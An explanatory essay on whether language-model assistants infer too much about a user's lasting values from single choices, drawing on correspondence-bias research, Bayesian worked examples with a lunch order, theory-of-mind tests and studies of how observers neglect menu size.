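# Do Language Models Infer Stable Values from a Single Choice Too Readily?

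## When one choice is weak evidence of a person's values

Language models increasingly act for particular people by ordering food, booking travel and recommending things to buy. To do this well, a model needs to estimate what its user likes and cares about. Users state some of this, and the model has to infer the rest from what they do. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) similarly separates explicit preferences from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context.

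Suppose an assistant handles a user's lunch orders. On the first day the menu has four dishes, and the user picks the lentil curry, the only one without meat. The assistant could record the user as a vegetarian and stop suggesting meat dishes, or it could record nothing. Most people would say it should do something in between, but how much should it infer from one lunch? A wrong guess can cause harm once the assistant acts on it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an agent which cannot tell settled preferences from unsettled ones may do things the user never authorised and present them as the user's wishes.

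Psychologists have studied this problem in humans since the 1960s, mostly by asking students to judge people who wrote assigned essays. They usually conclude that people infer too much about character from single acts. Few experiments have tested whether language models do the same.

### Disposition and situation

A disposition is a lasting feature of a person, such as a trait, a value or a standing preference. The situation is anything outside the person that shaped the act, such as orders, defaults, the available options, cost, time pressure or another person's needs. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare judging people to watching balloons. A balloon that rises in still air probably contains helium, but an observer should be less confident of that if it rises in a strong wind.

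Correspondence bias is the error of inferring a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation already explains. An example is concluding that a user is vegetarian because they ate a vegetarian meal, when the kitchen had run out of everything else. The fundamental attribution error, a term the psychologist Lee Ross introduced in 1977, is the broader claim that people generally give too little weight to situations and too much to dispositions when they explain behaviour. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, as the discussion forum LessWrong does in its entry on the subject. In that entry's example, onlookers see a man kick a vending machine and take him for an angry person, when he may just have failed a test and lost his money to the machine for the third time that week.

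Correspondence bias is a pattern in people's conclusions, while the fundamental attribution error is one proposed cause of it. Gilbert and Malone list four causes of the bias. Observers may not know about the situation, may have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it, may see the act as more extreme than it was, or may correct their first impression too little. An assistant that infers too much from a lunch order because nobody told it what was on the menu has a different fault from one that had the menu but ignored it.

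Overattribution means giving a disposition a higher probability than the evidence supports, and underattribution means giving it a lower one. Identifying either requires a standard for how probable the evidence makes the disposition.

### Motive, preference and value

Even when the user chose the curry from a full menu, it is unclear what the assistant should record about the choice. The user had some motive at that moment, perhaps wanting something light before a long meeting, and that motive can be gone by dinner. The choice may also reflect a lasting preference for vegetarian food when it is available. A value is broader than either. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life.

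According to Schwartz, almost any act bears on several values. Going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, while working somewhat against hedonism and self-direction. Similarly, one person might choose a vegetarian curry to protect animals or the climate, another out of religious obedience, and another on a doctor's advice, while plenty of people just like lentils. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer what someone values most from answers to specific attitude questions. For example, a person who names free speech as the most important goal for the country is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but might also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. Schwartz advises researchers who still want to infer values this way to ask a large number of questions across many areas of life and check whether the answers are consistent,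 which they may not be.

People seem to make these inferences in a definite order. In five studies, Malle and Holbrook (2012) showed observers a range of behaviours and measured which inferences they made most often and fastest. Whether the act was intentional and what the person wanted came first, followed by what the person believed, and then personality. So people who see the lunch order quickly infer that the person wanted the curry, and they are nearly always right. Problems start when they treat what the person wanted on Monday as a lasting fact about that person.

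### Bayes' rule and the lunch order

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Write V for "this user is a committed vegetarian" and C for "this user picked the curry", and read P(V | C) as the probability of V given C. Then:

P(V | C) = P(C | V) × P(V) / [P(C | V) × P(V) + P(C | not V) × P(not V)]

P(V) is the prior, the probability before the order came in. P(C | V) and P(C | not V) are the likelihoods, how often each kind of user would make this choice from this menu. The result is the posterior. A Bayesian observer, a reference model that updates by this rule, is the standard for how much a choice should change a belief.

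Suppose 10% of users are committed vegetarians. They choose the curry with probability 0.95, since a few skip lunch, and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.25, since it is one of four dishes. Out of 1,000 users, 95 of the 100 vegetarians and 225 of the other 900 order the curry, for a total of 320. Choosing the curry therefore raises the probability that this user is a vegetarian from 0.10 to 95/320, or about 0.30, which is three times as high but still below one half.

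In a second case, only the menu differs. The kitchen has little left besides the curry, so users who are not vegetarians order it with probability 0.90. Out of 1,000 users, 95 vegetarians and 810 others order it, and the posterior probability that a user who orders it is vegetarian is 95/905, or about 0.105. This is barely above the prior of 0.10, so the assistant learns almost nothing from the same order.

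Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, writes the rule in terms of odds, which makes repeated choices easy to handle. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. In this example, the odds start at 1 to 9. With the full menu, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, so each independent order multiplies the odds by 3.8. With the bare menu, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, barely above 1.

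| Curry orders so far | Full menu | Little else left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.116 |

It would take about 25 orders from the bare menu to carry as much information as one order from the full one.

A single choice can also be strong evidence. If the user is in a steakhouse where only 5% of non-vegetarians order the curry, one curry order raises the probability that the user is vegetarian from 0.10 to 0.68. The number of observations matters less than how differently the two kinds of user would have behaved.

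These figures are for the probability that the user is a committed vegetarian. The probability that the commitment comes from any particular value is lower still. If half of committed vegetarians avoid meat for the sake of animals, then after one vegetarian order from the full menu, the probability that this user is a committed vegetarian for that reason is about 0.15.

A real assistant is not given numbers like the 10% and the 0.25. According to *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a standard approach is to watch a user's choices and update a model of their preferences by Bayesian inference, but this requires past choices for the task, and a new service has none. The paper proposes having a language model state the prior by reasoning about how a user would trade off, say, price against quality. On most of the datasets, a prior based on the task description alone was almost as useful as one that also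 drew on information about the user. If that holds more widely, a model's general knowledge of menus and lunch may improve its first guess more than knowing the user's age or occupation.

### How much a strong situation should count

An older standard treats the bare menu more simply. Gilbert and Malone trace it to the psychologist Harold Kelley's "discounting principle", under which an observer should not attribute an act to a person's disposition when another plausible cause is present. If the situation was enough to produce the act, the observer should infer nothing about the person. On this view, even the small increase from 0.10 to 0.105 is a mistake.

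Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that this standard fits light bulbs better than people. During a power cut every bulb goes dark, so darkness is no evidence that a bulb is broken. Situations rarely determine what people do so completely. The paper's example is a museum visitor who drops money into a donation jar while a stern attendant looks on. Some visitors would walk past the attendant without giving anything, so the donation is still slight evidence of generosity.

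They make the idea exact by letting situation and disposition add up. If a is the probability of donating, s the strength of the situation and d the strength of the disposition, then

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

A visitor with d = 1 and no pressure (s = 0) donates 73% of the time. If an attendant's stare raises that to 92%, the stare is equivalent to s of about 1.5. Walker and colleagues then consider a population whose generosity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ask what an unbiased observer should conclude from one donation. With no pressure, the best estimate of the visitor's generosity rises from 0 to 0.39. It rises to 0.75 when the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway (s = −3), but only to 0.08 when the attendant pleads that the museum may have to close (s = 3). The estimate rises less as the pressure to donate grows, and it stays at 0 only when practically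 nobody would refuse. In that case, the Bayesian answer agrees with the discounting principle.

Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, gives two conditions that must both hold for it to be right to infer nothing from a choice. The situation must put equal pressure on everyone, whatever their disposition, and it must have come about independently of the person's disposition. The second condition is easy to miss. A user who eats at a restaurant with hardly any meat on the menu may have chosen the restaurant. If committed vegetarians are twice as likely as others to eat there, the order raises the probability that the user is one to about 0.19 rather than 0.105, and nearly all of the rise comes from the choice of restaurant.

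Often the assistant will not know which menu the user saw, but it can average over the possibilities. If the full menu and the bare one are equally likely, other users pick the curry with probability 0.575 overall, and the posterior is about 0.16. Not knowing the situation is a reason to update less, though many systems will have no field for recording that uncertainty.

### Overattribution and its opposite

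An assistant that raises its estimate from 0.10 to 0.30 after one free order has therefore made no error, because it should draw some conclusion about character from a single act. Overattribution means inferring more than a standard justifies, so an experiment that tests for this bias has to show that the inference from one choice was too large, not just that the assistant made one.

Jennings separates two standards for judging whether an inference is too large. A judgment is internally consistent if it follows from the observer's own assumptions, and externally valid if it matches the facts. For example, an assistant might assume that half of all users are vegetarians and, after a user chooses one curry, report a 0.79 probability that the user is vegetarian. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is badly wrong about its users. A test of consistency alone would miss the error. To catch it, a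 tester needs to know what share of the users who choose the curry are vegetarians. This is a test of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true.

That assistant's wrong prior is one of three sources of overattribution. Another is ignoring the situation. If the assistant treats an order from the bare menu as though the menu had been full, it assigns a probability of 0.30 when the correct value is 0.105. The third is treating a few observations as many. Suppose the user orders one curry, and the order appears in the chat, the receipt, and a summary the assistant wrote for itself. If the assistant counts these as three choices, it arrives at 0.86. Three real lunches can mislead in the same way if they share a cause, such as a vegetarian colleague visiting all week, because multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the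 observations are independent given the user's disposition.

The sources need different fixes, and it is often impossible to tell from the final number which one is at work, so a tester has to vary them separately. Forsyth did something like this with human readers of assigned essays about seatbelts. An essay in favour raised readers' estimate of the probability that the writer was in favour only slightly, from 60% to 66.5%, because they thought most people were in favour anyway. An essay against raised their estimate of the probability that the writer was opposed from 26% to 54%.

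Assistants can also infer too little. One that still puts the probability at 0.10 after three independent orders from the full menu, when the evidence supports 0.86, will keep offering the user chicken. People, too, sometimes overestimate the influence of the situation. Walker and colleagues recount a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone in which readers who already knew a writer's attitude still inferred that outside pressure had shaped the essay. A language model that never draws conclusions about anyone would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of bare menus, so the test also needs full menus and steakhouses.

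### What theory-of-mind tests leave open

Researchers have for several years tested language models on "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than ten recent sets of such tests and finds that most derive from this task and a few relatives, and that they cover belief more than any other mental state.

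Models now solve the standard false-belief tests. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined how one model does this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They found that components which respond to Sally's outdated belief respond in much the same way to an outdated photograph, or to a copied variable in a computer program that keeps its old value after the original changes. The skill seems to be largely a general ability to detect when a record no longer matches the world, though Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that part of it is specific to beliefs.

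That skill is of limited help with the lunch order. The Sally-Anne story supplies everything that determines Sally's belief, and the model has to predict her action. With the lunch order, an assistant sees the action and has to infer the values behind it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe this kind of inference as the classical notion of theory of mind, in which an observer has a theory of how mental states produce actions and inverts it to find the most likely mental state. Some of the tests that Chen and colleagues review also require inferring a belief or a goal from what a character does. In one of them, each question offers two answers, one much more likely than the other, and a model that picks the more likely answer is right whether it would have put the probability at 0.6 or at 0.99. The test therefore can't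 show whether a model overattributes by being too confident in that answer.

Repeated games come closer, since a player has to infer an opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 play 150 rounds against a computer opponent that adapted to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did. But 150 rounds give a player enough time and evidence to correct early guesses that were too confident. The total score does not measure how far the model's estimate moved after the first round, or whether it would have moved less if the opponent had only one sensible option.

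## The assigned-essay experiment and what it shows about people

Most of the evidence for correspondence bias builds on three experiments with psychology students at Duke University, which Jones and Harris reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). They were testing a theory that Edward Jones had published with Keith Davis two years earlier, not looking for a bias. According to the theory, an observer learns most about a person from an act that the person chose freely and that few others would have done. The observer should learn much less from an act done under orders.

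### Essays for and against Castro

In the first experiment, 51 students each read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba that either defended or attacked Castro. The experimenter said that a student at the University of North Carolina had written it in a political science exam. The essay had spelling mistakes and crossings-out, and was worth about a C+.

Each booklet also reproduced the exam question. In the choice condition, the question asked for an essay either defending or criticising Castro's Cuba, so the writer had picked a side. In the no-choice condition, the question assigned a side, and the essay always argued for it.

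The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude by guessing, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the writer would agree with each of ten statements. One statement was that Cuba had as much right as any country to choose its own form of government. Another was that the United States must destroy Cuba's communist government at all costs. Totals could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). When the readers answered for themselves, their totals averaged about 32.

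| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The bottom row is the evidence for a bias, because readers rated the two groups of assigned writers 21 points apart. If the exam question fully explained what the writers wrote, a favourable essay would be no evidence of the writer's opinion, and readers should have rated both groups the same.

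The two rows show that readers made some allowance for the assignment. When the essay was assigned, the rating of a pro-Castro writer fell from about 60 to 44, and the rating of an anti-Castro writer rose from about 17 to 23. This halved the difference between the two ratings, so the experiment does not show that people ignore the situation.

The readers also disagreed with each other most about the writers assigned to defend Castro. Those ratings had a standard deviation of about 12 points, against about 4 or less in the other three conditions. Jones and Harris inferred that some readers went mainly by the essay, while others disregarded it almost entirely because of the instructions. The mean of 44 can therefore combine two kinds of reader, which a test that reports only averages would not show.

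### Debates and speeches on segregation

Perhaps some readers in the first experiment had not noticed the exam question, or had not believed in it. In the second experiment, they instead read a handwritten draft of an opening statement for a college debate, and a team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. Readers clearly noticed when the side was assigned, since those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Even so, readers rated the attitudes of debaters assigned to opposite sides 17.59 points apart.

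This experiment also confirmed Jones and Harris's original prediction that choice would matter much more when the opinion was unexpected. Readers expected most students to oppose Castro, so a debater who attacked him got nearly the same rating whether the side was chosen (22.89) or assigned (23.74). A debater who defended him got a much higher rating when the side was chosen (57.67) than when it was assigned (41.33).

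One possible explanation was that a writer who can produce decent arguments for Castro probably has some sympathy with them. The third experiment made this explanation less plausible because the experimenter gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The experiment used tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, delivered in a northern or southern accent, and a scale from 15 to 105.

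| Experiment | Difference when chosen | Difference when assigned | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Castro | 42.24 | 21.23 | 50% |
| Debate statement on Castro | 34.78 | 17.59 | 51% |
| Segregation speech, northern speaker | 52.41 | 29.77 | 57% |
| Segregation speech, southern speaker | 51.92 | 25.28 | 49% |

In every case, about half of the difference remained when the position was assigned. Jones and Harris concluded that observers find behavior under orders more informative than "a rational analysis of act and context would suggest." They also conceded that the writers had some freedom. A student could in principle have refused the instructor, and even one who obeyed chose which arguments to use and how hard to press them.

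### How a puzzle about essays became a general error

According to Gilbert and Malone, the finding interested only a few dozen specialists for ten years, and they mostly ran more studies of assigned essays. Ross's 1977 paper drew wider interest by connecting it to other famous experiments. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, an experimenter told people to give someone else what they believed were severe electric shocks, and outsiders typically underestimate how many obeyed. Ross argued that readers of the Castro essays had made the same mistake about the debate coach. He called it the fundamental attribution error because he thought it explained both why participants acted as they did and why the results surprised people. The error concerns how people see others, whereas the actor-observer asymmetry is the claim that people explain their own acts by circumstances more than they do other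 people's acts.

Gilbert and Malone thought the term "correspondence bias" covered several different errors. In their account, an observer works out what the situation would lead most people to do, compares this with what the person did, and infers a disposition from any mismatch. Each of the four causes they identified disrupts this process at a different point.

An inference about someone can go wrong at the first step if the observer doesn't recognize how the situation affects behavior. Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran a mock quiz show in which they arbitrarily assigned people to be quizmaster or contestant. The quizmasters drew on obscure things they knew to write the questions, and the contestants missed most of the questions. Observers failed to see how much the role helped the quizmasters and concluded that they were brighter than the contestants.

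An observer can also know the situation and misjudge how strongly it influences people. Steven Sherman (1980) asked college students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it. Nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse, but about two thirds of students complied with such a request. This kind of mistake can greatly change what an observer infers from an essay. Suppose that 30% of students favour Castro and that all of them would write a favourable essay when told to. If two thirds of the others would comply too, a favourable essay raises the probability that its writer favours Castro from 0.30 to 0.39. A reader who thinks only a quarter of the others would comply would put that probability at 0.63.

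Knowledge of the situation sometimes distorts what an observer sees. Snyder and Frankel (1976) showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Viewers who were told beforehand that the topic was sex saw more anxiety in her ambiguous behaviour, and rated her a more anxious person, than viewers who were told it was politics. Among viewers who learned the topic only afterwards, those told it was sex rated her a less anxious person, because they allowed for the embarrassing questions without having read extra anxiety into the film.

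The remaining cause, a failure to finish the correction, has the most direct experimental support. In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) proposed that people infer a trait from behaviour more or less automatically and then adjust for the situation, which takes effort. If so, distracting people should interfere with the adjustment but not with the inference.

They tested this with 63 students at the University of Texas, who listened to a speech for or against abortion rights. The experimenter said that chance had decided the speaker's side. Half of the students also learned that they would soon have to write a speech of their own, which gave them something else to think about. Carleton College's *Belfast, Northern Ireland*, part of a teaching module on the bias, gives the mean ratings of the speaker's true attitude, on a scale from 1 to 13 where higher means more in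 favour:

| | Speech in favour | Speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive listeners | 8.7 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Distracted listeners | 10.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

Distraction nearly doubled the difference. A companion experiment suggests that this wasn't simply because the distracted listeners forgot that the speaker had no choice. In that experiment, people watched a nervous woman in conversation while memorising the topics that would have explained her nerves. According to Gilbert and Malone, these viewers had the explanation in memory but still failed to use it.

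Both groups in the abortion experiment heard the same speeches but drew different conclusions, so they cannot both have been right. The experiment does not show whether both groups overestimated how far the speeches reflected the speakers' own views, or whether only the distracted listeners did and the attentive ones were about right.

### Replications and culture

In 1990 Jones called the effect "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology." Researchers have reproduced it for more than 30 years and on topics other than Castro, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2010 study by Bauman and Skitka in which a majority of American adults, not just students, showed the bias, across demographic groups.

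Culture affects how people explain events. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error in Psychology* summarises a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which American children explained events more by disposition as they grew older, while Hindu children in India explained them more by situation. But when researchers ask what an essay writer really believes, the bias appears in both individualist and collectivist cultures. These results are compatible because a reader can explain an essay entirely by the instructor's order and still suspect that the writer half believes it.

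Repeated replication cannot establish that the pattern is a mistake, because nearly all of these studies compare readers with the same standard, which is that they should treat an assigned essay as no evidence of the writer's views.

### The case that readers reasoned well

Walker and colleagues reject that standard. In their additive model, an assigned essay is some evidence of the writer's views if some people would refuse to write it. A reader of a pro-Castro essay learns at least that its writer did not hate Castro enough to refuse the assignment.

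They applied the model to published essay experiments rather than running a new one, beginning with the exam essays. They gave free choice a strength of 0 and assignment a strength of 2, so 88% of students with no leaning would write what the question asked. They assumed that attitudes to Castro varied widely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. They then used Bayes' rule to infer each writer's most likely attitude from the essay and converted it to the 10-to-70 scale.

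With these settings, their formulas give ratings of about 60 and 20 for writers who chose to defend or attack Castro, and about 52 and 28 for writers who were assigned a side. The predicted difference between the assigned essays is 25 points, and the difference in the students' ratings was 21. A Bayesian observer with these beliefs would therefore have shown slightly more of the supposed bias than the students did.

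The general pattern does not depend heavily on the choice of 88%. According to Walker and colleagues, the effect becomes negligible only if readers think that more than 98% of neutral writers would comply. Evidence suggests that readers expect less compliance than that. Morris and Larrick (1995) repeated the Castro study and asked participants how likely people were to write the essay under various conditions. Participants expected 85% compliance on average, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates.

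The model also reproduces results that we would not expect if people simply ignored the situation. In a 1971 study, Jones and colleagues varied how strongly essays argued for or against legalising marijuana. Readers took a weak essay in favour as a sign of mild support if they thought the writer had chosen the side, but as a sign of opposition if they thought the side was assigned. People who reason like this are paying close attention to the situation. Walker and colleagues compare the weak assigned essay to a lukewarm letter of recommendation. The writer was more or less obliged to be positive, so a reader learns from how positive the letter is.

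The model can also explain Quattrone's finding that readers who know a writer's attitude still infer outside pressure. If attitudes do not fully determine what people write, then an essay in favour of legalisation is some evidence of pressure even when its writer supports legalisation. The fundamental attribution error predicts the opposite, since people who underrate situations should accept the attitude as a sufficient explanation.

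### How much depends on the rate of compliance

Matching the pattern is easier than matching its size. A strength of 2 means 88% compliance among neutral students, but committed opponents of Castro would refuse more often. Across the full range of attitudes that Walker and colleagues assume, compliance averages about 74%. The table below applies their formulas to other compliance rates and keeps their other assumptions.

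| Share of all students who would comply | Source of the figure | Predicted difference between assigned essays |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Compliance in Sherman's study | 30 |
| 74% | Setting used by Walker and colleagues | 25 |
| 79% | Rate that reproduces the real readers' difference | 21 |
| 85% | Average estimate in Morris and Larrick's study | 16 |
| 90% | For comparison | 11 |

The actual difference was 21 points. If the right compliance rate is 67%, readers inferred too little from the assigned essays, and if it is 85%, they inferred too much. Neither figure comes from the 1967 exam. Sherman's students were asked to support a controversial school policy, and more people would probably comply when a grade depends on it. The calculation also depends on how widely attitudes vary and how readers translate a belief into marks on a scale, and nobody measured either. The Castro data therefore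 cannot show whether readers inferred too much.

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that another explanation fits equally well. Readers might wrongly believe that an order guarantees compliance, and then also fail to discount the essay accordingly. Walker and colleagues prefer their own account because it is simpler, and leave it to defenders of the bias to show that both errors occur. The low ratings of the debater's freedom are some evidence of the first error. But a reader could choose "very little choice" and still expect one student in five to refuse, since the rating doesn't measure the probability of compliance.

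### Evidence that the objection does not explain

A less famous part of the debate experiment is harder for the rational account to explain. Some debaters who were told to defend Castro wrote an essay that argued both sides. Someone who resists an order to defend Castro probably dislikes him, whereas someone who obeys an order to attack him may have no strong view. Readers nevertheless thought the obedient attackers were more hostile to Castro, rating them at 23.74 and the reluctant defenders at 33.00, where a higher score means a more favorable attitude. Jones and Harris took this as further evidence that readers gave the instructions too little weight.

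Uncertainty about compliance does not easily explain the result. In the graded version of the model, where essays vary in strength, an observer would usually judge the reluctant defender to be more anti-Castro than the obedient attacker, unless the attack was much fiercer than an order alone would produce. But only seven readers rated the reluctant defenders, and Walker and colleagues analyse just the four basic cells. The comparison deserves a larger replication because the two accounts make different predictions about which writer will seem more anti-Castro, not just by how much.

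*On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* describes four laboratory studies that removed the uncertainty by giving people perfect information about both the behaviour and the situation. To avoid the bias, people only had to subtract the situation's effect from the behaviour, as a teacher might subtract the ten marks that an easy exam added to everyone's score. The bias persisted despite a range of attempts to remove it, and it extended to judgments of inanimate objects. This is the best evidence against the rational account, because an observer who knows exactly how much the situation contributed has no reason to guess that it contributed less.

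Scopelliti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from practical judgments. Their questionnaire measures how much a person neglects outside demands. High scorers were more likely to believe coerced confessions and to blame people for accidents. They were also worse at separating a fund's performance from the market's when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. These effects appeared even when participants had clear information about the situation, and remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Making the information easier to process reduced the bias among those most prone to it, which fits the idea that correction takes effort.

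This evidence shows that people overattribute in some tasks where the right answer is available, so they may well have done so in 1967. But it doesn't justify the original inference from the Castro essays, and it is weak evidence of how often people overattribute in daily life. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists deliberately build situations whose power people underestimate, because those are the interesting ones. Researchers would need to test separately whether people overattribute from ordinary choices, such as those made from a short menu.

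The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular pressures, and say that a model that simply assumed such misjudgments would restate the bias in terms of probability. Sherman's students may be an example of such misjudgment, since most of them wrongly expected to refuse. A reader who shares their expectation could be internally consistent, in Jennings's sense, and still judge far too many assigned writers to be sincere.

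### What a test needs to establish an error

The 1967 experiments could not show whether readers' inferences were wrong, because the experimenters supplied the essays and speeches themselves. There was no real writer whose opinion could be checked against a reader's inference, and nobody had counted how many students would obey an instruction to argue an assigned position. Showing that an inference is an error requires at least one of these facts.

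A tester can measure how strongly a situation affects behavior by giving the same instruction to people whose attitudes are already on record and counting how many people with each attitude comply. The tester should also ask the observers what compliance rate they expect, to find out whether their errors come from faulty reasoning or from a false belief about the situation.

In a 2021 study of a coin-tossing game, Walker and Vul used people's estimates to set the strength of the situation, which here was the difficulty of each throw. One group estimated how many people could land a coin in targets five feet away, ranging from a shot glass to a paddling pool. A separate group judged a player's skill from a hit or a miss, and their judgments matched what the model predicted from the first group's estimates. This is better than letting the researcher choose the strength, but nobody counted how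 many people of average skill actually make each throw, so both groups could have shared the same mistake.

A tester who has recorded the writers' true attitudes can check readers' judgments against them. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a policy take part, and the tester randomly assigns half of each group to write in favour of it. All 50 supporters comply, but 10 of the 50 opponents refuse. Supporters therefore wrote 50 of the 90 favourable essays, so the probability that the writer of any one of them supports the policy is about 0.56. A reader who answers 0.75 has overattributed, and one who stays at 0.50 on the grounds that the writers had no choice has inferred slightly too little.

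## How people overread choices from small menus and extreme options

Researchers who study ordinary choices can avoid the main weakness of the essay experiments because they can ask the chooser. Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026) did this in six preregistered experiments with 10,092 US adults, reported in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*. They tested whether people who see a choice consider how many options the chooser had.

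### Why the number of options matters

Suppose a diner's liking for each side dish is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other dishes, and the diner always orders their favourite. The more dishes there are, the more the diner is likely to like the one they order.

| Dishes on the menu | Average liking for the favourite | Chance that the favourite scores below 50 |
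|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 25% |
| 6 | 86 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 95 | about one in a million |

A diner who picks salad over nineteen other dishes almost certainly likes it, but one who picks it over a single other dish may well be lukewarm about it.

A kitchen that serves only two side dishes will probably keep the popular ones, so the true gap between short and long menus may be smaller than calculated. The experiments do not depend on this calculation, though, because the choosers reported how much they liked what they picked.

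### Choice set size neglect

A video from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Beidi Hu works, describes the first experiment. Participants read about ordering a side dish in a restaurant from a menu of either two or six dishes. They were randomly assigned a menu size and whether they would choose a dish or see what someone else had chosen. Choosers rated how much they liked their pick, and observers predicted how much the other person would like theirs. The other five experiments used the same basic design.

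As expected, choosers who picked from six dishes liked their pick more than those who picked from two. Observers consistently underestimated this effect. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), an article from VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated a pick from two options much like a pick from six.

The choosers' reports show only how much predictions should differ between the two menus. Observers who make the same prediction for both could be too high for the short menu or too low for the long one, and only the first error would be overattribution. The ratings also concern one dish on one occasion, which is narrower than a lasting taste and much narrower than a value.

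Hu suggests that observers neglect the menu partly because they assume other people's choices reflect a stable preference, whatever was on offer. Consistent with this, *An Asymmetry in the Perceived Informativeness of Self vs. Others' Preference Expression* (Luo, Jung and Spiller, 2024) found in four preregistered studies with 2,219 participants that people often regard other people's statements of preference as more informative than their own. They therefore believe that predicting someone else's tastes takes less information than predicting their own.

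### What made observers notice the menu

Hu, Moon and VanEpps found three ways to reduce the neglect of menu size. Observers took more account of it when they considered several sizes at once. They also did so when the chooser had ranked the options instead of picking one, perhaps because hearing "ranked first" makes people wonder how many options there were. The simplest change was to have observers recall the number of options before predicting.

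That last change gave observers no new information, so ignorance of the menu can't explain their original answers. VanEpps concludes that people can reason correctly about the menu but don't consider it unless something draws their attention to it. That rarely happens in everyday life, because people usually see one choice at a time.

Other research shows that people do take the number of options into account in some cases. *Who Likes It More?* examines consideration sets, the options that a person likes well enough to consider choosing. People infer that someone with a smaller set likes the options in it more, and marketing professionals made the same inference. This is sensible, because someone who would consider only two restaurants in town is picky. A menu with two dishes isn't evidence that the diner is picky, since the kitchen chose the dishes. An assistant that records only "chose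 from two options" loses the information about who made the list, and a short list can be evidence for or against a strong preference depending on who made it.

The options available also distort judgments about people in general. Reit and Critcher (2020), in *The Commonness Fallacy*, found that people overestimate how often others will choose a common but bland option, such as vanilla ice cream, over a rarer and more exciting one, such as tiramisu. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they explain that people often predict what others will choose from how commonly it is chosen. But vanilla is on nearly every menu, so people order a lot of it even if many of them would have preferred tiramisu. The error shrinks when people think about what others like, for example by asking which of two desserts would please more wedding guests.

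### Extreme features and inferred motives

A two-party election is a very short menu. Hu points out that people in such an election may vote more because they dislike the other candidate than because they support their own, and that observers who overlook this will think voters are further apart than they are. Observers also tend to infer what a voter cared about, which goes further than inferring how much the voter liked the candidate.

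Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019), in *I know why you voted for Trump*, studied how people infer the reasons for someone else's choice. They distinguish an attribute's value, such as how strict a candidate's immigration policy is, from its weight, such as how much that policy mattered to the voter. Observers can see the value but have to guess the weight. Across seven studies, observers guessed the weight from the value, and when the chosen option had an extreme feature, they assumed that feature had motivated the choice. Barasz and colleagues call this the value-weight heuristic. They also found that extreme features made observers feel they knew more about the chooser's preferences, and that this feeling led them to assign the feature more importance.

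*Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018) describes one of the studies, conducted after the 2016 US presidential election. People who had voted for Hillary Clinton judged how important Donald Trump's immigration policy had been to his supporters, and Trump voters reported how important it had been to them. Clinton voters' estimates were higher than Trump voters' reports. Those reports are an imperfect standard. A voter moved mainly by immigration may not want to tell a researcher so, whereas people have little reason to hide how much they like a side dish. People also don't always know why they voted as they did.

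The same pattern appeared when people explained why someone had moved to a particular city, so politics cannot be the whole explanation. Those who thought the weather in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, was more extreme were more likely to assume that people moved there for the weather. An article from Esade, the business school where Barasz and Evangelidis worked, quotes the paper as finding this "even when controlling for the actual city." Observers therefore drew different conclusions about the same move depending on what they thought of the climate. This does not prove that the perception caused the inference, since people who care a lot about sunshine may both notice it more and assume that others share their taste.

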